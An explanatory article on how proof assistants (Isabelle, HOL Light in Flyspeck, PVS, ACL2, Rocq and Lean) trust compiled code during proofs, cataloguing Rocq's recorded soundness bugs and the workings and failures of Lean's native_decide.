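Users can also change what the code generator prints. For example, Isabelle can print the logical "and" as ML's `andalso`, which is faster than a generated function. If a user typed `orelse` by mistake, the compiled program would treat "and" as "or", and `eval` could then accept `True ∧ False`. Isabelle does not require a proof that the printed text is right. Haftmann calls these settings "completely axiomatic" and advises users to avoid writing their own. `thm_oracles` lists the evaluator, so its output would be the same whether the setting was right or wrong.

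When a program's answer is easy to check, no oracle is necessary. Haftmann divides a 44-digit number by 7 in compiled code and treats the quotient only as a hint. The simplifier multiplies the quotient by 7 through the kernel, and a general lemma about division then gives the theorem. If the compiled code had returned a wrong quotient, the product would not have matched and Isabelle would have produced no theorem.

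### The Kepler conjecture, in both systems

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on large computer calculations. Twelve referees spent years on it but could not fully certify it, so Hales started the Flyspeck project to formalize the proof. A large collaboration completed the formalization in 2014.

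The proof turns every possible counterexample into a graph that records which balls are close neighbours. A computer lists all the tame graphs, which are the graphs that satisfy certain restrictions. Each tame graph gives a system of inequalities about distances and angles, and a second computation shows that the system has no solution. The argument also uses nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, which a third computation checks.

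According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), the plan was to use Coq for the nonlinear inequalities, Isabelle for the graphs and the linear systems, and HOL Light for the rest. By the end, the project used HOL Light for everything except the graphs.

| Part of the proof | How it was checked | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main mathematical argument | HOL Light's kernel | about 300 pages of text | about 5 hours |
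| Linear systems | HOL Light's kernel, with hints from outside software | 43,078 systems | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light's kernel | more than 23,000 after subdivision | about 5,000 processor-hours |
| Tame graphs | ML code generated by Isabelle | about 2 billion graphs examined | a few hours |

The linear systems took little computation to check because they allow the same trick as the division by 7. Hales and colleagues give the example x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding the first gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67. But x is at least 5, so 2.42x is at least 12.1, and the system has no solution. The hard part is finding the multipliers. Flyspeck used an ordinary optimization program to find them and another program to correct its answers, which could be imprecise. HOL Light then only had to multiply and add.

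The nonlinear inequalities have no comparably short certificate. To prove that x is greater than arctan x for every x between 1 and 2, a program can compute an interval that must contain all values of x − arctan x. A crude calculation gives the interval from −0.11 to 1.22, which doesn't prove the inequality because it includes 0. Using the function's derivatives narrows the interval to 0.108 to 0.927, which does prove it. Flyspeck's inequalities have up to six variables, and when an interval was too wide, the program split the region and tried again on each part. An unverified search found the splits in advance, but HOL Light had to derive the result of every arithmetic operation in the final calculation.

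Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that his OCaml programs for the inequalities, which used the processor's floating-point arithmetic, ran in about 10 hours. The formal check took roughly 500 times as long, though the programs and machines differed, so the comparison is loose. Alexey Solovyev made the check much faster by storing large addition and multiplication tables as theorems, so that a program could look up a result instead of deriving it. He also used only as many digits as each calculation needed and cached intermediate results. The check finished in under a week on 32 cores running in parallel. A second run at Radboud University took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

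The tame graph proof, which uses reflection with native evaluation, shows how much time `eval` could save. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the original Java search as Isabelle definitions and proved that it finds every tame graph. The remaining step was to show that every graph the search finds is in a stored list of 18,762 graphs. Because that statement has no unknowns, Isabelle could compile it to ML, run it and accept the result. Hales cites later experiments by Solovyev which suggest that HOL Light could do the same computation in about 3,000 hours.

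That is hundreds of times slower than Isabelle, but it is less time than the project's nonlinear inequalities took, so time alone did not rule out a proof through HOL Light's kernel. The larger obstacle was moving the work between systems. An unmaintained tool existed for translating Isabelle proofs into HOL Light, but it could not have translated a step that consisted of running ML code. The collaborators translated the statement of the graph theorem by hand and left it in HOL Light as an assumption. Hales calls this hand translation the weakest link in the project. By contrast, Mark Adams could export the main argument and replay it in HOL Zero, another member of the HOL family, because it consisted entirely of kernel steps.

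HOL Light's strictness also caused a smaller problem. The nonlinear inequalities were proved in many separate sessions, and HOL Light cannot pass a theorem from one session to another without repeating the proof. The team modified HOL Light to accept a theorem without proof if a file contained the right fingerprint, computed from the statement and every definition and axiom behind it. They used this version only to combine the inequalities, but the combined theorem depends on the modification and on the files being genuine. Adams advised anyone auditing such a proof to assume malicious intent.

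Hales and colleagues report hundreds of small errors in the original mathematics and a bug in the Java program, which had caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs. They report no false result from Isabelle's generated code or from HOL Light.

### PVS: trusted and untrusted Lisp

PVS is a proof assistant from the research institute SRI International. Its ground evaluator translates definitions into Common Lisp and runs them. *Evaluating, Testing, and Animating PVS Specifications* (Crow, Owre and colleagues, 2001) explains that the evaluator can handle most expressions without unknowns, including statements about every number in a finite range, which it tests with a loop. The evaluator computed the factorial of 120 in less time than its clock could measure.

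At first the evaluator was mainly a testing tool. A user could call it during a proof, but SRI International's *PVS Ground Evaluator* notes that this only displayed the answer and left the goal unchanged. An error in the Lisp code could therefore mislead a user but not prove a theorem. PVSio, a package included in PVS since version 5.0, connected the evaluator to the prover. According to NASA, PVSio's `eval-formula` command uses the generated Lisp code to simplify goals. In a NASA example, the command proves that the square of an approximation to √2 is greater than 2, and PVS prints "Q.E.D."

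PVS also has semantic attachments, pieces of Lisp code that a user writes and connects to a name in the logic. They resemble the programs that FOL's users could attach to any symbol. Crow and colleagues show how easily even a sensible attachment goes wrong. Suppose a user connects PVS's sine function to Lisp's. For 13/25, Lisp computes about 0.49688, which the attachment converts to the fraction 1513/3045. This fraction is only close to the true value, and a user can prove from the axioms for sine that sin(13/25) is not 1513/3045. If the prover also accepted the Lisp result, it would have proved a contradiction.

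They constructed this example as a warning. They recommend attaching the code to a separate function, with an axiom that this function differs from the sine by less than some small amount. Better still, the user can define the first few terms of the sine's power series in PVS and let the ground evaluator generate the code. Evaluating twelve terms took a millisecond.

In 2001, PVS flagged any proof that used an attachment. The later `eval-formula` does not run attachments. NASA's *PVSio* demonstrates this with the goal that `RANDOM` is different from `RANDOM`. Two calls to a random number generator usually return different numbers, so the goal would normally evaluate to true in Lisp, but it is false in the logic, where everything is equal to itself. PVS leaves the goal unproved and reports that a formal proof cannot use an attachment.

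Code generated from definitions still depends on the Lisp compiler, and the NASA slide describes the method as "as Sound as the Lisp Engine". The type checker also requires the user to prove certain conditions, such as that a divisor is never zero, and SRI International's *PVS 2.3 Experimental Features* warns that evaluation assumes they all hold.

### ACL2: a logic of Lisp programs

ACL2 is the successor to NQTHM, Boyer and Moore's prover, which also ran compiled Lisp. ACL2 users write definitions in a side-effect-free subset of Common Lisp, and each definition is both a program and an equation in the logic. When a goal contains a function applied to known values, the prover can run the function and replace the call with the result. ACL2 does not need to translate the definition into another language first, and it treats the calculation as an ordinary proof step.

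The logic and the programming language still differ in one way. As ACL2's *Guards* explains, functions in Common Lisp may be undefined for some inputs, whereas every function in the logic has a value for every input. For example, the Lisp function `cdr` returns a list without its first element. In ACL2's logic, `(cdr 7)` is the empty list, but Common Lisp does not define the result of applying `cdr` to a number. One compiler might stop with an error and another might return whatever is in memory. If ACL2 accepted that value as the result, it could prove an equation that is false in the logic.

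A guard is a condition that describes a function's intended inputs. The guard of `cdr` requires a pair or the empty list. ACL2 keeps two executable versions of each function:

1. The submitted function is the user's own Lisp definition. It is the faster of the two.
2. The executable counterpart is a version that ACL2 generates, with extra code for checking guards.

For example, a function `foo` might replace the first element of a list with 1 by calling `cdr`. If the user gives `foo` the guard that its input is a list, ACL2 can prove that `cdr` will never receive a number. After this proof, called guard verification, ACL2 runs the submitted function whenever the input satisfies the guard, and the executable counterpart otherwise. ACL2's *The relationship between guards and evaluation* states that ACL2 and Common Lisp give the same results as long as no call violates a guard.

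Guards do not restrict the logic. A user can prove theorems about `(foo 7)`, whose value in the logic is the list containing only 1. According to ACL2's *GUARD-MISCELLANY*, guard verification affects only how fast ACL2 can evaluate a function and whether raw Common Lisp executes it correctly. A user can also verify the guards of a theorem. ACL2's *VERIFY-GUARDS* says the theorem will then hold when run in any Common Lisp, unless memory or another resource runs out, and its truth will not depend on the values the logic assigns to undefined cases.

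Guard verification protects against calls whose result Common Lisp leaves undefined, but it cannot detect a compiler that mishandles a valid call. The host Lisp system is therefore in the trusted base of every ACL2 proof, as it would be anyway because ACL2 is itself a Lisp program. As in Coq, ordinary calculations are not specially marked. ACL2 warns only about tools that go beyond its normal rules. For example, *oracle-eval*, which evaluates expressions in programs, works as intended only after the user enables a feature that introduces a trust tag. A trust tag labels code whose soundness ACL2 does not guarantee.

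## Errors recorded in Rocq's fast evaluators

A finished Rocq theorem doesn't show whether a fast evaluator helped to prove it, so users need to know how often these evaluators go wrong. The developers keep a public list of critical bugs in stable releases since Coq 8.0. Most entries give the faulty component, the affected versions, who found the bug, whether `coqchk` had it too, and how likely someone is to trigger it. The copy shipped with Coq 8.20 (2024) has 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones.

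Nineteen of the fixed bugs are listed under "Conversion machines", which covers the kernel's ordinary evaluator and the two fast ones. Two of those bugs concern only the ordinary evaluator. The table sorts the other 17 by cause, along with a native evaluation bug filed under library axioms and two of the unfixed bugs, making 20 entries. The developers did not group the bugs this way, and a few entries could go in more than one row.

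| Cause | Entries | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and readback | 4 | Constructors shared a tag; different names became one; functions came back as floating-point numbers; native code miscomputed record fields of unknown records |
| Comparison of values | 2 | Function types; modified arrays |
| Arithmetic | 4 | Long multiplication; large shifts; leftover values on the stack; a clash with the garbage collector |
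| Memory corruption | 6 | Very large expressions (two entries); floating-point operations; arrays (two entries); ill-typed expressions |
| Universes and context | 4 | Lost or confused universe levels (two entries); infinite data in the wrong environment; a cache that tactics could alter |

### Different things with the same encoding

One bytecode bug let anyone prove `False` by defining a large enough data type. When a program takes apart a piece of data, the virtual machine uses the data's tag to choose a branch. OCaml's memory layout gives the tag one byte, which can hold only 256 values, so in a type with more constructors than that, some constructors share a tag.

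Suppose a type `big` has 300 constructors, `C0` to `C299`, each carrying a number, and the tags repeat after 256. `C7` and `C263` then share a tag, and the virtual machine cannot tell them apart when it runs this function:

```
Definition is_c7 (x : big) : bool :=
  match x with
  | C7 _ => true
  | _    => false
  end.
```

Kernel reduction of `is_c7 (C263 0)` gives `false`, but the virtual machine jumps to the branch for `C7` and returns `true`. Coq accepts `eq_refl` as a proof of either result, depending on which evaluator is used. Together the two proofs give `true = false`, from which `False` follows.

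The bug entered Coq in version 8.1, released in 2007. Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found it, and Benjamin Grégoire fixed it in March 2015. That month, the GitHub user clarus (2015) published *Falso*, which exploits the bug to prove `False`. The developers give the bug no risk rating. Few people would write a type with 257 constructors by hand, but a program that generates Coq definitions, for example from a processor's instruction set, easily could.

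Native evaluation had a similar problem with names. Coq allows Greek letters in names and OCaml did not, so the translator replaced `α` with `__U03b1_`, where 03b1 is the letter's Unicode number. But `__U03b1_` is also a valid name in Coq. A user could define `α` as `True` and `__U03b1_` as `False`, and both would have the same name in the compiled program. The trivial proof of `True` would then pass as a proof of `False`.

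Pierre Letouzey and Dénès found this bug, which affected Coq 8.5 and its first patch release. Letouzey fixed it in May 2016, about four months after 8.5 came out. This bug also has no risk rating. Nobody is likely to choose the name `__U03b1_` by accident, but someone looking for a false proof would need only a couple of definitions.

Jason Gross found the `native_compute` bug that the developers filed under axioms. Readback has to identify the kind of value the compiled program returned, and it could misidentify a function as a floating-point number and rebuild it as an arbitrary number. Anyone using both floating-point numbers and `native_compute` could prove `False` this way from Coq 8.11 to 8.17.1, about three and a half years.

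### Comparing function types and arrays

To decide whether two function types are the same, an evaluator has to check that their argument types match and that their result types match. Native evaluation compared the wrong parts in every release from 8.5 to 8.16.0, for nearly seven years, until Guillaume Melquiond found the error. The developers rate the risk as "systematic", which presumably means that the comparison went wrong routinely and not only in unusual cases.

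Such a basic error probably lasted so long because few proofs use native code to compare function types. A proof by reflection normally ends by comparing `true` with `true`, so the code for comparing function types never runs.

The error in array comparison came from the bookkeeping that lets Coq overwrite arrays in place. Suppose `a` is an array containing 0 and 0, and `b` is the same array with its first entry changed to 1. Coq keeps one block of memory, which now contains 1 and 0, plus a note that the first entry of `a` is 0. A correct comparison uses the note to reconstruct `a`. Coq versions 8.13 to 8.16.0 could skip this step, compare the block with itself and conclude that `a` equals `b`, which implies 0 = 1 because those are the arrays' first entries.

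Maxime Buyse and Andres Erbsen found this error, and Erbsen wrote an exploit for it. Kernel reduction, bytecode evaluation, native evaluation and `coqchk` all had it, so neither avoiding `vm_compute` nor rechecking the compiled file gave any protection.

### Issue 11321 and other wrong arithmetic

Coq has an operation that multiplies two 63-bit integers and returns the product, which can be up to 126 bits long, as two 63-bit words, one high and one low. On 32-bit computers, Coq emulates this operation in software, and in versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 the emulation was wrong. Michael Soegtrop and Melquiond found the bug, which is number 11321 in Coq's issue tracker. The developers call the risk critical because every computation with `BigN`, a library for large natural numbers, was wrong on those machines.

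The register originally described this as a bug in the virtual machine, and the developers' test for it ran only the virtual machine. *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine*, a thread on the Rocq forum, shows that the bug also occurred outside it. A user reproducing old inconsistencies installed 32-bit Coq 8.10.0 in a container and multiplied 2³² by 2³¹. The product is 2⁶³, with a high word of 1 and a low word of 0, but Coq returned a high word of 2, which makes the product 2⁶⁴. The user got the same wrong answer from `vm_compute`, `native_compute` and `compute`, which uses the kernel's ordinary reduction. 64-bit Coq 8.13.0 gave the right answer with all three.

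Another forum member agreed that the bug was misclassified, and the 8.20 copy of the register now lists it under all three evaluators. The same entry still describes `coqchk` as unaffected, giving as the reason that it contains no virtual machine. That reason would be enough only if the bug were confined to the virtual machine. `coqchk` relies on ordinary reduction, so it may well have had the bug too, though nobody in the thread tested it.

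Issue 11321 also shows a limit of checking one evaluator against another. All three agreed on 2⁶⁴, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The wrong result contradicts the axiom that defines multiplication, which requires the two words to add up to the true product.

The operation `addmuldiv` shifts the bits of one integer to the left and fills the gap with the top bits of another. The virtual machine got large shifts wrong in every version from 8.10 to 8.19, almost five years, until Martin Karup Jensen reported the error. The developers think someone could have hit it by chance, though not through the library for large numbers.

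The virtual machine also failed to clear values off its stack after some operations on the older 31-bit integers, so later instructions could pick up the wrong value. Catalin Hritcu found that bug, and Dénès fixed it in September 2015. The developers wrote "lost?" in the field for the exploit. Pierre Roux and Melquiond found the fourth arithmetic bug, a clash between the 32-bit emulation and OCaml's garbage collector, before it reached a stable release.

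### Memory corruption

Every version from 8.1 to 8.12.1, spanning nearly 14 years of releases, had a buffer overflow bug in the virtual machine. Applying an unknown function to a very large number of arguments could make the machine write past the space it had reserved and overwrite whatever came next in memory, because it collects all the arguments in a single accumulator. The developers rate the risk as medium.

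A related overflow was still unfixed in Coq 8.20. Triggering it requires a record with a very large number of fields, a huge group of mutually recursive functions or very deeply nested local definitions. In Coq compiled with OCaml 5, the same input makes the virtual machine loop forever, which cannot be used to prove a false statement.

Coq 8.13 introduced three more memory errors, all found by Melquiond. Floating-point operations could overflow a buffer in 8.13.0. Changing an entry of an array could corrupt memory in 8.13.0 and 8.13.1 if the array or the position was unknown. Arrays that mixed unknowns with floating-point numbers could also corrupt memory until 8.14.1, in native code as well as bytecode.

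The mixed-array bug probably arises because OCaml packs arrays of floating-point numbers more tightly than other arrays and picks the layout when it creates the array. This is safe in an ordinary OCaml program, where all the entries have the same type. But in a Coq array, an accumulator can stand for an unknown number, and OCaml would then treat a reference to the accumulator as if it were the number itself.

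The developers describe these three bugs as allowing arbitrary code execution. In the worst case, someone writing a proof could choose the overwritten bytes so that the processor runs their own instructions inside the proof checker. Someone who triggered such a bug by accident would more likely see Coq crash, without producing a theorem. The developers say a crash is the more likely result of the floating-point overflow.

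The developers make a similar judgement about the other unfixed bug, in which an unsafe tactic passes an ill-typed expression to a fast evaluator. Gaëtan Gilbert and Erbsen found the bug, which dates back to version 8.1. The developers say it should only cause a crash "outside a deliberate attack". That is much more reassuring for a mathematician working alone than for anyone running a service that accepts proofs from strangers.

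Four of the six memory errors affect only the virtual machine, and none affects only native code. The virtual machine's interpreter is written in C, where the programmer has to reserve the right amount of memory by hand, while native evaluation leaves most of this work to the OCaml compiler.

### Universes and context

Types in Rocq themselves have types. If one type contained every type, including itself, `False` could be proved by a relative of Russell's paradox. Rocq therefore sorts types into levels, called universes, and records constraints on their order. An evaluator that compares two expressions must respect these levels as well as the values.

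The virtual machine handled universe constraints incorrectly for about two years, in every release from 8.5 until 8.7.2 fixed the bug, and possibly since 8.1. Dénès found the bug, and the 8.7.2 release note describes it as critical. A few months later, Coq 8.8.1 fixed another universe bug in the same machine, also present since 8.5. Gross had found that the machine mishandled definitions that can be used at more than one universe level. The developers list the risk of this second bug as "??".

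A bug with infinite data, such as an endless stream of numbers, affected both fast evaluators from version 8.9 to 8.16.0. When comparing two definitions of such data, the evaluators could look up variables in the wrong environment, so that a name referred to the wrong thing. Gilbert and Pédrot found the bug. Exploiting it would have required carefully constructed definitions, and its rating is low.

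Gilbert also found, with a hint from Pédrot, that a tactic could interfere with the virtual machine's cached values. The machine evaluates a definition only when it needs it and then, as Melquiond explains, caches the result. Coq lets users define local names within a section of a file, for example `n := 0`. Roughly, a tactic could replace the definition of `n` without checking that the old and new definitions were equal, which left the wrong value in the cache. This was possible from Coq 8.1 to 8.16.1, a period of about 16 years.

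The exploit seems to require an unusual combination of commands. But it undermines the usual argument that users don't have to trust tactics, because the kernel would repeat the computation and get the tactic's wrong value from its own cache.

### Comparison with the rest of the kernel

| Section of the register | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Typing rules | 6 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Primitive projections (a compact way to read the fields of a record) | 3 |
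| Conversion machines | 19 |
| Conflicts with library axioms | 6 |
| Other | 3 |

The typing rules, universes and modules together have 18 fixed bugs, almost as many as the conversion machines. A fairer comparison leaves out the four conversion bugs that involve the ordinary evaluator and adds Gross's floating-point bug. The fast evaluators alone then account for 16 of the 49 fixed bugs, about a third.

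The ordinary evaluator is a better comparison because it does the same job. It appears in four entries, while the fast evaluators appear in 18 of the fixed ones, even though every Coq proof relies on ordinary reduction and many never call a fast evaluator. Part of the difference is that there are two fast evaluators, with more code in total, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless they are also more error-prone.

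The error counts cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many proofs call `vm_compute` or `native_compute`. They also depend on who looks for errors. Melquiond found or helped find the errors in eight of the 20 entries, and without his work the fast evaluators would seem a good deal safer than they are. The virtual machine appears in 16 entries and native evaluation in nine, but this does not show that native evaluation is safer, because the virtual machine is almost nine years older and available on more installations.

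The register is also incomplete. The developers mention from memory several bugs in beta versions, including some in native compilation, but give them no entries. Seven of the 20 entries have no risk rating, or only question marks. The 8.20 copy predates the termination-checking errors that Rocq 9.1 fixed in 2025 and the seven proofs of `False` found in March 2026, so the fast evaluators would account for a smaller share of the errors in a current count.

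Nine of the 20 entries involve machine integers, floating-point numbers or arrays. Users who avoid these types avoid nearly half of the known bugs, but they also lose much of the speed. Grégoire's proof about the virtual machine would not have helped with any of the nine, because it covered a mathematical machine that had none of these types. The proof also would not have revealed the tag collision if tags in his model could be arbitrarily large, as they usually can in a mathematical description.

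None of the entries mentions a published theorem that turned out to be false. This fits the low ratings for many of the bugs and the fact that most people who write proofs are trying to prove something true. The absence of such a theorem is weaker evidence than it looks, because a false theorem that nobody has rechecked would not be in the register either.

### Rechecking with coqchk

Since `coqchk` contains neither fast evaluator, it protects users from nearly all of these errors. The developers list it as unaffected by 19 of the 20. The exception is the array comparison error, though issue 11321 probably affects it too.

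Running `coqchk` has also revealed bugs that nobody was looking for. Enrico Tassi ran it on the Mathematical Components library and discovered that Coq was not saving certain universe constraints in its compiled files. The developers thought someone could have exploited this error by mistake.

`coqchk` has weaknesses when the file comes from someone else. Until version 8.19, it did not properly check that a compiled file was well formed, and Mario Carneiro found that a specially made file could crash it or make it run arbitrary code. In the 8.20 copy, the developers also note that it checks too little about how a file declares primitive types and operations. A normal run of the Coq compiler produces neither kind of file. Someone who receives an untrusted proof should therefore ask for the source, compile it and run `coqchk` on the result, preferably on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

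When ordinary reduction is too slow to check a proof, a user could at least check it with both bytecode and native evaluation. Fifteen of the 20 bugs affect only one of the two, so in most of those cases the other would have given the correct answer. This requires an installation with native compilation, because without it `native_compute` runs the bytecode virtual machine and both checks would use the same evaluator.

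### Finding calls to a fast evaluator

`Print Assumptions` still does not report calls to `vm_compute`, although since version 9.2 it also searches the types of the axioms it finds for further axioms and lets a user ask about several theorems at once.

`Print Assumptions` can also miss things it is supposed to show. Three entries in the register describe ways to switch off one of Rocq's safety checks without the command showing it, and two of them were still unfixed in 8.20. `coqchk` rejects the resulting files in all three cases. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a software vulnerability database, describes a newer problem of this kind. The universe check can remain off after a module closes, and `Print Assumptions` then reports that a proof of `False` depends on no assumptions. A Fedora bug report, *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (Vasilev, 2026), lists packages of Rocq 9.3.0 as containing the fix.

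One has to look at the proofs themselves to find the computations. The source may contain `vm_compute` or `native_compute`, the cast symbols `<:` or `<<:`, or the tactics `vm_cast_no_check` or `native_cast_no_check`. The last two insert the cast without running the program first, so only the kernel does the computation, and it still checks the result despite the "no check" in their names. Melquiond recommends combining `vm_cast_no_check` with `abstract`, which stores part of a proof as a separate lemma, to avoid repeating slow computations.

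A text search misses any evaluator that a tactic calls internally. But the casts remain in the finished proofs, so a program that went through every stored proof could list them all.

### CompCert and the limits on native_compute

Monniaux and Boulmé's search for direct calls in CompCert's proofs likewise could not rule out calls inside tactics. They also used the `-o` option of `coqchk`, which lists the places where a development has switched off Coq's termination check, and found none in CompCert.

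The `coqchk` result may be better evidence about the evaluators than the search for calls. If the run covered all of CompCert's files, ordinary reduction repeated every computation in them, including those hidden inside tactics. In that case, an error confined to the virtual machine could not have produced a false theorem in CompCert. CompCert's computations are small enough to repeat this way, but those of the four-colour theorem may not be.

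Rocq places some limits on native evaluation for technical reasons. An installation can leave out native compilation. For some time, `native_compute` was also unavailable when Rocq was compiled with OCaml 5. According to the release notes for version 9.2 (Rocq Prover, 2026), it was available again as of 27 March 2026, but only on some computers with x86 processors, because the new support contains architecture-specific code.

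## Lean's native_decide before 2026: how it worked and how it failed

Rocq users have to search stored proofs to find out whether they rely on a fast evaluator. Lean's designers tried to spare users this search by making native evaluation depend on an axiom, which the axiom report would list. However, the report had two gaps before 2026, and compiled Lean code gave several answers that contradict the logic. The original mechanism lasted until version 4.28, and version 4.29 introduced the replacement that Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up*.

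### From a statement to a program

`native_decide` is a tactic for statements that a program can settle, such as this one:

```
∀ n < 50, (n * n + n) % 2 = 0
```

It states that n² + n is even for every n below 50. Before Lean can run anything, it needs a program that decides the statement, so it looks for a value of type `Decidable P`, where P is the statement. Such a value is either `isTrue h`, where `h` is a proof of P, or `isFalse h`, where `h` is a proof that P is false. Lean's library has these values, called instances, for many kinds of statement, and Lean can combine them. Here it combines an instance for claims about all numbers below a bound with one for equations between natural numbers, which gives a program that tests the 50 cases.

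This is proof by reflection with the test and its correctness theorem rolled into one, since the program cannot answer `isTrue` without supplying a proof. Lean has three ways to evaluate it:

| Tactic | What evaluates the instance | How often | Addition to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | The elaborator, which turns source text into expressions, and then the kernel | Twice | Nothing |
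| `decide +kernel` | The kernel | Once | Nothing |
| `decide +native` | Compiled code | Once | The compiler, the interpreter, the runtime and every replacement annotation the program uses |

`native_decide` is another name for `decide +native`. Its main advantage is speed, but it can also finish some proofs on which `decide` and `decide +kernel` get stuck. According to the Lean Language Reference, those two may fail on a function whose recursion relies on a proof that some quantity keeps shrinking, because they have to reduce that proof to evaluate the function. The compiler discards proofs, so compiled code doesn't have this problem. None of the three accepts a goal containing a local variable, such as an unknown k from earlier in the proof, unless the user first turns the goal into a statement about every k.

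Avoiding the compiler does not rule out errors. In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, a discussion Rute (2025) started, Bhavik Mehta gave an example in which `decide +kernel` proved a false statement about the degree of a polynomial. The degree was 0, but Lean accepted that its square was not 0. The developers fixed the error in pull request 8060.

### The kernel's call to compiled code

Two declarations connect compiled code to the logic:

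```
reduceBool   : Bool → Bool
ofReduceBool : ∀ a b, reduceBool a = b → a = b
```

The first is an opaque function, which means that the logic knows its type but cannot unfold its definition. The second is an axiom. When a user calls `native_decide` on the statement about n² + n, Lean goes through these steps:

1. It defines a new constant, here called `test`, whose value is `true` or `false` depending on what the instance returns.
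2. It compiles `test`.
3. The tactic builds a proof that applies `ofReduceBool` to `test`, to `true` and to a proof by `rfl`, Lean's counterpart of `eq_refl`.
4. The kernel has to confirm that `rfl` proves `reduceBool test = true`. It recognizes `reduceBool`, runs the compiled code for `test` and puts the answer in place of `reduceBool test`.
5. If the answer is `true`, both sides match. The axiom then gives `test = true`, and a standard lemma turns this into a proof of the original statement.

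The kernel makes this call only if the argument of `reduceBool` is a constant, as Gabriel Ebner explained in the thread *Proofs with opaque Bool functions* (Mac 2021). This is why step 1 is necessary. The call goes to Lean's interpreter, which executes the compiler's intermediate code.

Mac wanted to prove that the string "zero" contains the letter e. Ordinary tactics failed because the library's search function was partial, meaning that Lean had accepted it without a proof that it terminates. Lean's logic treats a partial function as an unknown constant about which almost nothing is provable. `native_decide` proved the claim by running the code. Besides saving time, native evaluation can establish facts about such functions that kernel reduction cannot, so there is no kernel result to compare with the compiled one.

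Mac next tried to prove that all ten English names from "zero" to "nine" contain an e. The compiled code returned `false` for "two", and the kernel rejected the proof. In step 4, then, the kernel checks only that the program returned the answer the proof needs.

Nearly all the power of `native_decide` comes from the way the kernel evaluates `reduceBool`, rather than from the axiom `ofReduceBool`. Suppose a user defines one constant as `true` and another as `false`. The kernel runs both and confirms that `reduceBool` returns `true` for the first and `false` for the second. Unfolding the constants gives `reduceBool true = true` and `reduceBool false = false`. Since `true` and `false` are the only truth values, `reduceBool b = b` holds for every `b`, which is what `ofReduceBool` states. An accurate axiom report therefore has to track `reduceBool` itself, but until October 2023 Lean's report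 tracked only `ofReduceBool`.

### Checking a solver's certificate with bv_decide

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic also relies on this mechanism. It proves statements about bits and fixed-width machine integers, for example that (x AND y) + (x XOR y) equals x OR y for all 64-bit x and y. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, so no program could test them all. Instead, `bv_decide` assumes that a counterexample exists and derives a contradiction. Lean's documentation describes the procedure:

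1. A verified translation turns the statement into a circuit of simple logic gates. This is called bitblasting.
2. The tactic turns the circuit into a list of clauses, each saying that at least one of certain conditions holds.
3. An external program, the SAT solver CaDiCaL, looks for values that satisfy all the clauses. If it finds some, they are a counterexample, and the tactic stops.
4. If there are none, CaDiCaL writes a certificate of this.
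5. A checker written in Lean, with a Lean proof of its correctness, goes through the certificate.

Such a certificate lists intermediate clauses along with the earlier clauses that imply them. For example, the clauses "p or q", "p or not q" and "not p" can't all be true. The first two imply p, since q is either true or false, and p contradicts the third. A certificate would list p as a clause that follows from the first two. Checking such steps is routine even when finding them is hard.

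Users need not trust CaDiCaL, because the checker would reject a wrong certificate. Isabelle's division example and Flyspeck's linear systems used outside hints in the same way, but those projects checked the hints through the kernel, while `bv_decide` checks the certificate with compiled code.

In the discussion *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) suspected that `bv_decide` used compiled code more often than necessary and argued that the kernel could handle small certificates. Henrik Böving replied that checking the certificate was only part of the work. The kernel also needs evidence that the clauses given to CaDiCaL correspond to the original statement, which `bv_decide` provides by running the bitblasting again inside the compiled check, using hash tables with up to hundreds of thousands of entries. Problems from actual users had circuits of hundreds to millions of gates, and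 Böving estimated that a kernel version would help with perhaps 0.1% of them. Carneiro's experience was with mathematics, where problems are often tiny, but the tactic's users were mostly in industry and software research. Mathlib had no examples to offer because it bans native evaluation.

### Replacement annotations

Compiled Lean code often does not run the definition that the logic uses. For example, the logic defines natural numbers as chains of successors, but compiled code uses processor arithmetic and GMP, a library for large integers. Annotations make substitutions of this kind possible. `implemented_by` replaces one Lean function with another, and `extern` replaces a Lean function with code from outside Lean, usually in C. `csimp` replaces one function with another based on a theorem that the two are equal.

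Suppose a library defines a function `isPrime` that correctly but slowly tries every possible divisor. The programmer uses `implemented_by` to make compiled code run a faster test for odd numbers, which accepts n if 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Every odd prime passes this test, but so does 341, which is 11 × 31, because 2¹⁰ is 1024, or 3 × 341 + 1, and so 2³⁴⁰ also leaves remainder 1. In the logic, `isPrime 341` is `false`, and `decide` can prove this. The compiled code returns `true`, so `native_decide` also proves that `isPrime 341` is `true`.

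The error is in the unproved claim that the two programs agree. The compiler worked correctly, and the definition of `isPrime` is correct. A theorem that uses native evaluation depends on every such claim about the code its program runs, including claims in libraries the user has never looked at.

Only `csimp` requires a proof, and this requirement has a loophole. In the thread *Type theory of lean 4*, started by Cheval (2022), Carneiro pointed out that `implemented_by` could redirect a program to a function with a `csimp` theorem whose proof is incomplete. The program would then depend on the missing proof, but the axiom report for a theorem based on its output would not show this. He wrote that an `implemented_by` annotation has "all the ease of use and power of an added axiom".

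Carneiro considered these extension points a bigger problem than the compiler. Without them, the compiler would be a fixed program that people could audit once, whatever code it compiled. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, did not think this would be enough. Nobody had volunteered for the audit, which would also have to cover the low-level C code in the runtime. He saw GMP, which the kernel uses for arithmetic, as much less risky than the compiler. GMP has a clear specification and a long history of testing, and other packages could replace it, whereas Lean had only one compiler, which was new. De Moura said the compiler contained many bugs that people could exploit to prove `False`. He also said he deeply regretted adding `reduceBool`, which the user he had built it for never used.

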